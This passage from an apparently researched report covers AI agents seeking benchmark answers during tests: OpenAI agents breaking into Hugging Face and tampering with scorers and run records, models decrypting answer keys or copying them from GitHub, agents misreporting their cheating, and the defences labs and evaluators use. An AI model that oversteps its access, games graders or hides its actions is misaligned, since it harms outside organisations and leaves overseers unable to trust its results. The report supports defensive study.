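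The private part was material that other people had added. The search for logins started when an agent noticed a Hugging Face dataset that its owner released only on request. The dataset contained records of the Chinese model GLM-5 attempting CyberGym. Such records may show how the scorer responded, as well as any working solutions.

The theft doesn't seem to have helped the agents much. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because they were finding nothing that would help them trick the scorer. The agents never found a general way to trick it during the period the team studied.

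### Solutions or the scorer

In its July statement, OpenAI described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face similarly concluded that the agents meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge". But Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were instead trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Their first piece of evidence is that the agents could already calculate the right flag for any task without attacking anything. Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and checked the method against a real one.

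The second condition held the agents back. They had read in the ExploitGym paper that a model would examine the record of each attempt, so they expected it to disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their own flag called themselves "poisoned", because the record would show this even if they later staged a convincing attack. They needed to either fool the model or alter the record.

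The agents broke into another company's servers to get around a model-based check of the records, but OpenAI wasn't running such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The tasks the agents were stuck on also support this reading. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If a task is impossible, nobody's files contain a real solution, so an agent can pass only by deceiving the scorer.

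The figure of 198 is oddly low if the benchmark's creators are right that 30–40% of the tasks (269 to 359) are impossible. Their estimate may be too high, or some of the correct answers OpenAI recorded may have come from cheating, since its setup accepted a flag without checking how the agent got it.

The agents had also been working on the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of the activity on the board went into replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of attempts, and tampering with the grading. Some agents risked their own scores to help. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer run. A few agents left behind small programs that would send a message to the board when the scorer started. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that runs the scorer.

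Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These categories overlap. An agent might look for the record of an earlier attempt for its solution, for what it revealed about scoring, or for some other reason. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later coordinated much of the attack, was looking for logs of earlier attempts at its own task. "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration," it reasoned. Many agents had no clear idea of what they would find.

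On balance, the case for the scorer is stronger. Hugging Face had only the agents' actions and the logs it recovered from the hijacked sandbox, and it said it had inferred their motive. OpenAI made its July statement one day after linking the attack to its own models. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning from about 1,300 runs. But OpenAI had that reasoning too, and in August it still wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It also reported that some of them had tried to hide from the scorer how they got their flags.

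In either account, the agents were trying to get evaluation data. The difference matters for protecting that data, because if they were mainly trying to get the scorer, locking away the answer key wouldn't have removed their reason to break in.

### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation was short for an event of this size. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour had developed during training and whether OpenAI had responded well. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

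Wijk and colleagues also couldn't read most of what they were given. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. They hadn't checked the classification of the 100 agents in detail, so the split between 60% and 30% is only a rough guide. The claim that agents had calculated the flags is better supported, because it rests on dated messages and a comparison with a real flag.

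OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, and the team paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also withheld some figures about budgets and the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The team admits that it kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by what it wrote.

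Nobody knows what the leading agents would have done with the stolen files if they had been left to finish, because they all stopped at the same time on 12 July. OpenAI's restrictions did not cause this gap.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know which model was behind the attack. The notice didn't mention a benchmark or OpenAI.

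OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then realised the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

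It took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify the intruder, even though the agents left plenty of evidence. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions. The agents had also left some of their logs in a sandbox that Hugging Face could access, and OpenAI had kept a record of their reasoning. A human thief copying the same few files would have left much less evidence. Hugging Face might still have noticed the intrusion, but it would have had to guess the purpose from the names of the datasets.

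### What the break-in says about the case for theft

The break-in is evidence that outsiders can reach evaluation data, at least when a large hosting platform holds it. The agents started with no inside knowledge and got in through leaked logins and flaws in how the site processed uploaded files. Hugging Face wrote in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, in a passage reposted by skybrian, that a capable human attacker could have used the same flaws. The agents stood out for how many routes they could try and how quickly they moved on from the ones that failed.

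Other AI companies with models this strong could probably steal a rival's tests the same way, without needing to hire hackers. Abstatisticalconsulting argues that the attack required no more hacking skill than GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had already shown. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the method for running commands on a Hugging Face server, though by then other agents had worked it out and the board was full of advice.

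The case is much weaker evidence that a lab would want to steal tests. OpenAI had no commercial reason to steal these files. It was running ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were, and a score inflated by cheating would have made them look more dangerous. Two of the benchmark's sixteen authors work at OpenAI, so the company could probably have asked for the solutions. The agents weren't trying to sell anything either, and the data was useful to them only because they were taking the test.

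The agents didn't face the deterrents that a rival lab's managers face, because no court can imprison an agent and an agent has no job or reputation to protect. Many of them recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and others decided against emailing a dataset's owner because that might count as manipulation. The hesitations that Wijk and colleagues quote are about ethics and the limits of the task, not prosecution. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

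The argument for expecting theft assumes that someone weighs the value of the data against the risk of getting caught. Nobody at OpenAI did that here, and the agents pursued a passing score with little regard for anything else, so the argument needs to be extended to cover cases like this. Cheaper legal routes and heavier penalties might make a lab less likely to order a break-in, but they would prevent one like this only by giving the lab a reason to contain its agents better. OpenAI has since tightened its containment, but agents have also gone looking for answers in smaller incidents elsewhere.

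OpenAI's legal risk is unclear. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the United States wasn't charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of its author's control and led to his conviction under that law. The cases differ because Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The Act punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI intended this. A lab that wanted a rival's tests could also claim that its agents had acted on their own, and investigators would then need to see the instructions the lab had given them.

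## Other cases of AI agents seeking answers during tests

AI models fairly often look for answers during tests, but most look in places open to anyone. The mildest cases involve a web search, or a file that the tester left accessible by mistake. Some models go further and download the benchmark's own files, or work out how to decrypt its answer key. The most serious cases are attacks on private computers, like the one on Hugging Face. Only those attacks could count as theft, and very few are publicly known.

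### Answers found while the test is running

CAISI distinguishes answers that a model learned in training from answers that it finds during the test. It uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses its tools during a test to get information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't copy a fix that someone else will write later. Solution contamination can affect even a benchmark released after the model, because an agent with internet access can look up the answers.

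Hamin and Edelman also describe grader gaming in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which amounts to reward hacking during a test. In the invented library example, a model would game the grader by leaving the Sunday error in place and writing code that gives the right fine only for the dates it expects the checks to use.

In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for both kinds of cheating, and people checked each successful case. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. As in ExploitGym, a model solves a puzzle by finding a flag. However, competitors have published write-ups of many of the puzzles. GPT-5 found an answer online in three runs, and OpenAI's older o3 did so in one. In one of these runs, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", part of the flag's format, and submitted the match.

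On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the programs they needed. Turning it off wouldn't have prevented every case, because agents also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file in the test environment.

Looking up answers produced 0.3% of the results on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents gamed the grader more often on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, which requires them to exploit a particular software flaw. In 4.8% of runs, the agent passed by overwhelming the server until it stopped responding. These figures are lower bounds, and they average over models that behaved very differently. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the checks on five of 498 SWE-bench tasks, while CAISI found no such cases among the four other models.

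Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the SWE-bench checks, but this didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores the original checks before grading.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of the drop could have come from losing access to legitimate reference material on the site.

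Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic avoided this ambiguity by making versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

### Kimi K3 and the files on GitHub

In August 2026, the American testing firm Frontier Security ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tests that used benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute. Rather than look up a single answer, the model connected to GitHub, where programmers share code, and copied the benchmark's public files to its own disk. It then read the answer key from that copy instead of solving the task.

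The first reports called Kimi K3's behaviour an escape, and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reported that the model had bypassed its sandbox and reached information outside it. On 8 August, Frontier Security clarified that the sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed access to a list of sites, including GitHub, so that agents could install software, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Kimi K3 used a connection that its testers had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet.

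The files were public, so this was not theft either. But copying an answer from a file takes almost no hacking skill, so the result was useless as a measure of it.

Yaron Singer, chief executive of Frontier Security, which sells model evaluations, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that would have stopped this behaviour. That explanation looks incomplete, because GPT-5 and o3, commercial models from a company that invests heavily in safeguards, also copied answers from the web in CAISI's tests. The list of permitted sites seems to me a better explanation than the model's nationality or missing guardrails.

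### The encrypted answers to BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Its answer key is public but encrypted. On two of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test and decrypted the key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

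The model first searched for answers legitimately, processing about 30 million tokens of text in twelve languages on one question. After hundreds of failed searches, it suspected that such an oddly specific question had come from a benchmark. It checked 122 questions from a benchmark called GAIA and ruled it out. It then had other agents look for more candidates, and they found BrowseComp.

BrowseComp's publishers had used XOR encryption, which combines text with a key so that applying the same key again restores the text. The key was in the benchmark's public code. Opus 4.6 read the code and wrote its own decryption program, but its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file. It found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It then checked the answer to one of the two questions with an ordinary web search, and submitted the other answer straight away.

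The model tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, sometimes because the file was in the wrong format and sometimes because the site required a login. So the encryption was a weaker barrier than a login page. This kind of encryption can keep readable answers out of training data, but it can't stop an agent that can read code and run a program from decrypting them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists eleven questions that the model solved in unintended ways when several agents worked together. They make up 0.87% of the benchmark, which matches the rate The Decoder gives, so that rate must cover more than the two decryptions. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the eleven questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

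Anthropic had put no restrictions on the model's search, so it doesn't classify the behaviour as a security problem. The case shows more about the model's ability than about its willingness to break rules. Developers can no longer assume that a model won't recognise a benchmark or that a password in public code will delay it for long.

### How often models cheat on the UK institute's tests

CAISI counted successful cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates for a much broader category, attempted cheating, in hacking tests where a model has to find a flag inside a simulated environment. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules, or going outside the task's scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut.

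An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's written reasoning where AISI had access to it. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. Since the monitor can miss some attempts, the rates are lower bounds.

Every model tested cheated in some of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

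These figures don't measure how often models tried to find the answers. The common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for leaks, but also attacking machines that weren't the target, which a model may do only to find an easier way into the target.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, which seems to conflict with the experiment on impossible benchmarks. The two studies used different models and tasks, and AISI suggests that how a model is trained matters as well as how capable it is. Capability probably matters more for whether an attempt to cheat succeeds than for whether a model makes one. Of the models CAISI studied on Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest, managed to find answers online.

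A developer also can't rely on its models to report what they did. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said a forbidden action was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. If an agent took private test answers, its developer would probably have to learn this from records of the agent's actions.

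AISI manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has raised the scores. This review takes time, and AISI warns that evaluators under time pressure may not be able to do it properly. It adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attempts on evaluators' own systems

One of AISI's tests contained a mistake that made it impossible to solve. The model taking it wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI lost no information, but said the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

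Of the smaller cases, this one is most like the break-in at Hugging Face. Both started with tasks that the agents couldn't solve, though according to Wijk and colleagues, the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Opus 4.6 also turned to the answer key only after hundreds of failed searches. Agents may be most likely to go after evaluation data when a task is faulty or far too hard, and such tasks are not unusual in benchmarks for the strongest models.

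Epoch AI holds the private FrontierMath problems. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff. The events occurred during an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves, and involved an outside company called Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. If they had broken in, they might have exposed test questions, whether or not they were looking for them.

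Even a very rare behaviour can cause regular incidents if testers run enough tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in one 2026 review. If one run in 50,000 led to an attack on a computer that held test answers, that many runs would include about three attacks. Evaluators therefore have to plan for break-ins by the models they test, even if nobody at the developer wants their data.

### Attacks that were not about the answers

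Anthropic's review found six runs in which Claude models reached the systems of real outside organisations. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. According to ComplexDiscovery, the models kept reasoning as if they were in a simulation even when the evidence suggested otherwise. They were attacking what they took to be part of the exercise, not looking for its answers. Meta confirmed a similar case involving its Muse Spark 1.1 model. An evaluator's mistake gave the model internet access, and it exploited a weakness at another company.

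UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in a separate set of hacking tests. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The agents hadn't escaped from a sandbox, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It had also turned off the developers' safety filters. Both were standard in its hacking tests.

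Other agents used aggressive methods to get public information that would help them answer a question. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had tried a basic SQL injection, an attack that hides a database command in an ordinary request to a site, on a US Department of Education website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the agents made more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. The data they wanted appeared to match a question about school counsellors and bullying in Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark. If so, the agents were researching the question rather than looking for its answer key.

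Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lists a case in its collection *Incident Investigations*. During runs of public benchmarks, models from MiniMax, xAI and the makers of GLM tried to get past registration and bot checks connected with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The volunteers who investigated couldn't establish that any model had succeeded.

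## How labs and evaluators keep evaluation data secure

The argument for expecting theft also assumes that an outsider can reach the data. Developers and evaluators have tightened their security since the summer of 2026, but most of the new measures are meant to keep agents inside their sandboxes, and the best-known standards protect model weights. Test items are often stored outside these protected systems, in contractors' documents, on hosting sites and in the records of old runs.

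### From the writer's laptop to the archive

If a freelance programmer writes the invented library task at home, the complaint, the faulty code, the repair and the hidden checks all start out on a laptop that the evaluator doesn't control. The programmer could keep a copy, sell the task to a second client or paste it into a chatbot. To prevent this, evaluators mostly rely on confidentiality agreements and instructions, which are hard to enforce. They can limit the damage by spreading the work. If 60 people each write five tasks of a 300-task benchmark, one dishonest writer can leak less than 2% of it. But reviewers and project managers see far more, and a contractor such as Mercor collects everyone's work in one place.

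A single stolen login can expose an entire stored benchmark. The usual protections are encryption, a short list of people who can open the files, and a log of who does. Encryption protects stored files from a thief who takes the disk, but not from one who logs in as an employee, because the system decrypts the files for any authorised account. The intruders at Mercor and Hugging Face both used stolen or leaked credentials. If an evaluator kept the answer key in a separate system with different logins, a thief would have to break into both systems to get the tasks and the answers.

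Intruders can also replace a test's files instead of copying them. In July, agents at OpenAI got an internal server to store their own files under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, a package of the software a task runs on. OpenAI found no evidence that any test used the replacement. Evaluators can guard against this by recording a fingerprint calculated from each file's contents and rejecting any file that doesn't match.

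Running a test means sending its questions to the model, and if the model is closed, they go to the developer's servers. An agent can also search the machine it works on, and agents in CAISI's tests found a Cybench answer in a configuration file this way. Evaluators usually guard against this by giving the sandbox only what the task needs, cutting it off from the internet and keeping the answer key elsewhere.

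The scorer uses both the answer and the model's work, so it should run where the agent can't reach it, after the agent has stopped. If the library task's hidden checks ran in the agent's own sandbox, the agent could read them or change their results. Even when the scorer is well isolated, every score reveals a little about the answers. Baidu's team exploited this in 2015 by submitting at least 200 times. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions and report only a total instead of marking each item.

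Records of finished runs may be the easiest part to steal. A record of a successful run contains a working solution, but more people and programs can open these records than the answer key, because researchers want to reread them, compare models and publish examples. METR's near miss in May came from a website for publishing such records.

### METR's data categories

METR has described its own security in unusual detail. METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

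1. Published data, such as finished results.
2. Unpublished results and records that involve only public models, and the keys that give access to those models.
3. Results and records from private models, or records that include a model's hidden reasoning. Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning or to models without their normal safeguards also belong here.
4. Confidential business information, such as a developer's training methods and release dates.

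Test tasks aren't listed in any of the four categories, which are based on how secret the model is, not the task. If a public model solved one of METR's unpublished tasks, the record would contain the solution but belong to the second category, where METR tries to put few obstacles in its researchers' way. If an unreleased model failed the same task, the record would belong to the third category, even though it might contain nothing useful to someone trying to steal the test.

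These priorities make sense for METR because developers are unlikely to give early access to an evaluator that leaks their plans, and METR eventually publishes much of its own work. But METR's statement that attackers reached no sensitive information doesn't by itself rule out a loss of test tasks. Its more specific findings are better evidence against such a loss. METR found that the March thief took only a key, and it found no indication that the May attackers saw unpublished data.

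For the two sensitive categories, METR relies on information barriers, which are rules and software settings that restrict people to the projects they work on. According to METR, only researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its output, and they work in a private copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open. These barriers limit what an intruder can reach with one stolen account and what one employee can leak.

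The barriers depend on knowing who is logging in. METR's central identity system accepts only FIDO2, a login standard in which a physical key or a trusted device proves the user's identity to the genuine site. A thief who lures an employee to a fake login page gets no password to reuse. Most services also accept only devices that METR has approved. METR periodically reviews people's permissions. It also sends logs from most of its systems to software that looks for signs of a stolen account. Alerts still unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior or to a wider group.

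METR published this description on 17 February 2026. The next month, an attacker took an API key from a researcher's personal cloud server, which was outside most of these controls. The permissions limited the damage because the researcher had no sensitive access. But a researcher could just as easily copy a test item to a personal server, where METR's internal barriers would not protect it.

METR has since clarified its rules on storing its data and credentials on outside machines, and it reviews any application that researchers want to put on the public internet. After the attacks in May, it moved its public websites to a separate environment. A bug like the one in the transcript viewer should now expose only what is in that environment, so METR mainly has to avoid copying private records into it. It also hired a head of security, made its credentials expire sooner and shut down systems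 it no longer needed.

Outsiders have checked some of these protections. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II audit would also test whether the controls worked over several months. METR's security consultant, Calif, attacks its systems to look for flaws. METR had the certification and a careful written policy before May, but still left a way into unpublished data on a site that attackers were probing. Academic groups that write benchmarks in their spare time are probably easier targets.

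### What developers changed after July 2026

In July, one flawed internal service gave OpenAI's test agents a way to reach the internet. In the plan it set out in its August report, OpenAI assumes that any single barrier may fail. Under the plan, risky code must run in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder or an agent accesses them.

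AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI believes the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff received an alert about the same benchmark in June and let the run continue, so the pause rule may matter more than the speed of the alert.

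Help Net Security's August article *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that some training and testing of OpenAI's Astra models met the new standards, but many workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to better environments.

OpenAI's attempts to break its own barriers are better evidence of its security than its plans are. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that its attacking agents had escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A barrier also failed outside these tests, though monitors caught the breach. OpenAI paused its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model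 safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards. According to EconoTimes, research models now train without live internet access, and if one reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically pauses its work. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from the most capable models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI doesn't claim its sandboxes can't be breached. California has sued the company over at least 80 escapes from test environments and wants a court to order safeguards, which could turn some of these voluntary measures into legal duties.

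Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to a different failure, in which an outside evaluator mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access. It describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and temporarily took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. Anthropic concedes that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The drive reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, but Anthropic lists no results for test data.

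In August, Anthropic installed software that monitors its hacking tests. If a model tries to escape or aggressively probes its surroundings, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model, and the keys for using the model should stay outside the sandbox. Before a test, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close supervision. The evaluator should also confirm that each task is solvable, which reduces both an agent's reason to look for answers and its chances of finding them.

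In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the behaviour that led to this, including cases where Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. An agent that does this might also get around the restrictions on a benchmark's files.

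Cutting internet access for every test also means that Anthropic doesn't have to know which tests are connected, which it had got wrong before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them only while collecting records to share with METR, and they included a fourth break-in. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

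Since its own incident in July, the UK institute has required testers to justify internet access in its hacking tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. In July, its general security monitoring raised an alert on the 28th, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

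Google and Meta don't appear to have published comparable accounts of how they isolate their tests.

Most of these measures protect everyone outside the company from a developer's AI agents. They also make it harder for those agents to reach the developer's answer keys, but they offer less protection against an employee who copies a test or an intruder with a stolen login. Much of the evidence that they work comes from the developers themselves.

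### Standards for protecting model weights

The best-known security scale for AI developers comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. The first level covers amateurs, and the second covers professionals who go after easy targets. The third covers criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth covers their top-priority operations.

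Most of the people who attacked AI contractors and evaluators in 2026 would belong at the second or third level of RAND's scale. A third-level attacker is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to $1 million. The full budget is at least twice the price of 250 ordinary training tasks, so a rival lab would do better to buy tasks than to attack an evaluator with third-level security. But Mercor's attackers had spread their malicious code to many companies at once, so each additional victim cost them very little. AI agents have also made skilled hacking much cheaper since RAND drew up the scale.

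One strong defence of model weights relies on their size. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A company can limit its outgoing traffic so that copying the weights would take, say, 60 days, which gives staff time to notice. The private CyberGym archive that OpenAI's agents copied was only 16 megabytes, so copying it at the same speed would take less than a minute and a half.

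Companies' safety policies also concentrate on weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security as a common element, found in 11 companies' policies. It also has headings for how often to test models and how thoroughly to bring out their full abilities, but none for keeping the tests secret. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's, mainly to prevent the theft of weights from models with dangerous abilities. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its access controls and security tests as protecting "training environments and high value algorithmic secrets". Either phrase could be read broadly to include model tests, but neither mentions them.

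Labs have good reasons to make protecting model weights a higher priority than protecting tests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards indefinitely, whereas evaluators can write new questions if the old ones leak. This argument is weaker for tests of dangerous skills, because their questions and answers may themselves be harmful.

Security standards for model weights also do little for contractors such as Mercor and evaluators such as Epoch AI, which hold valuable tests but not developers' frontier models. Even if a developer reached RAND's fifth security level, a contractor could still keep its answer keys in an online spreadsheet.

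### Hiding the test from the developer

Even a tester with perfectly secure systems has to reveal its questions to the developer of a closed model in order to test it. The ARC Prize Foundation limits this exposure by never sending its fully private puzzles to AI companies. It has a public set for developing systems and a semi-private set for testing closed models. The fully private set is for a contest where teams submit programs that run on the contest's machines without internet access.

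The private puzzles are much safer, but companies won't hand over their best models for the contest, so those models are never tested on the private puzzles. If the two sets are equally difficult, a much higher score on the semi-private puzzles than on the private ones would be a sign of a leak. Nobody can make that comparison for the strongest closed models, where it would be most useful.

If a developer agrees not to retain prompts, a thief has less time to find the questions on its servers. If the developer keeps the prompts anyway, the agreement mainly helps by giving the tester a legal claim should a copy turn up later.

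Keeping the answer key and the scorer on the tester's own servers is cheap and works with any model, but it does not protect the questions. If the model's weights are public, the tester can protect them too by downloading the model and running the whole test in-house.

Secure hardware could hide the questions from the developer of a closed model while hiding the model from the tester. Some processors can encrypt the memory of a protected area, often called an enclave, so that even the server's owner can't normally read it. For the library benchmark, the tester and the developer would agree on a program that loads the model, runs it on the questions, scores the answers and releases only the total. The server would load this program into an enclave, and the processor would sign a fingerprint of the program with a key the manufacturer had built into the chip.

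Both sides would check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the agreed program's. If the fingerprints matched, the developer would send its weights and the tester would send its test, each encrypted so that only this enclave could decrypt them. The developer would learn the score but not the questions, and the tester would never get the weights.

Both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. A program that wrote the questions to an ordinary log file would leak them however good the chip was. Whoever owns the server can also tamper with it physically. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors by connecting equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. A developer that ran the enclave in its own data centre would be well placed to try this, so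 a neutral host would be safer.

Hiding the run also makes cheating harder to catch. The UK institute has people read the records behind its published results, and both it and Anthropic want monitors that can stop an agent mid-task. If only the total score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the records. The two sides could agree to release the records to the tester, but a developer might refuse because they contain the model's hidden reasoning. Without that agreement, the monitor would have to run inside the enclave too, and the tester would have to trust one AI model to watch another without any human review.

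## How benchmark designers make stolen answers less useful

A tester can assume that some test items will leak and design the benchmark so that a thief gains little or leaves traces. Researchers developed most of these methods for accidental contamination. A developer that had stolen a test would try to avoid detection and could get around most of them.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's author puts in the test files. If a model can reproduce the marker, the files were probably in its training data. Developers who want to avoid training on the test can also search their data for the marker and delete any file that contains it.

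*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether AI agents discriminate, includes a 28-character canary string in its public code repository and on every item of an unpublished set. The detection program searches a model's output for exact copies of the canary, then for near copies. It counts how many single-character edits would turn each stretch of text into the canary, so a copy with one wrong character is a 96% match.

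According to the benchmark's documentation, if a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the repository, that is evidence of a leak from the private set. But almost any developer could have downloaded a public repository, so a separate string for the private items would be more informative. A tester could also put a different string in each copy it gives to its contractor, its hosting company and each evaluator. If a model produced one of these strings, the tester could tell which copy had leaked.

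A thief can remove a canary with one search-and-replace. A thief who leaves it in might still escape notice, because models don't memorise every string they see. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which used canaries to study leaks of private data, found that how a canary embeds its secret greatly affects the risk of memorisation.

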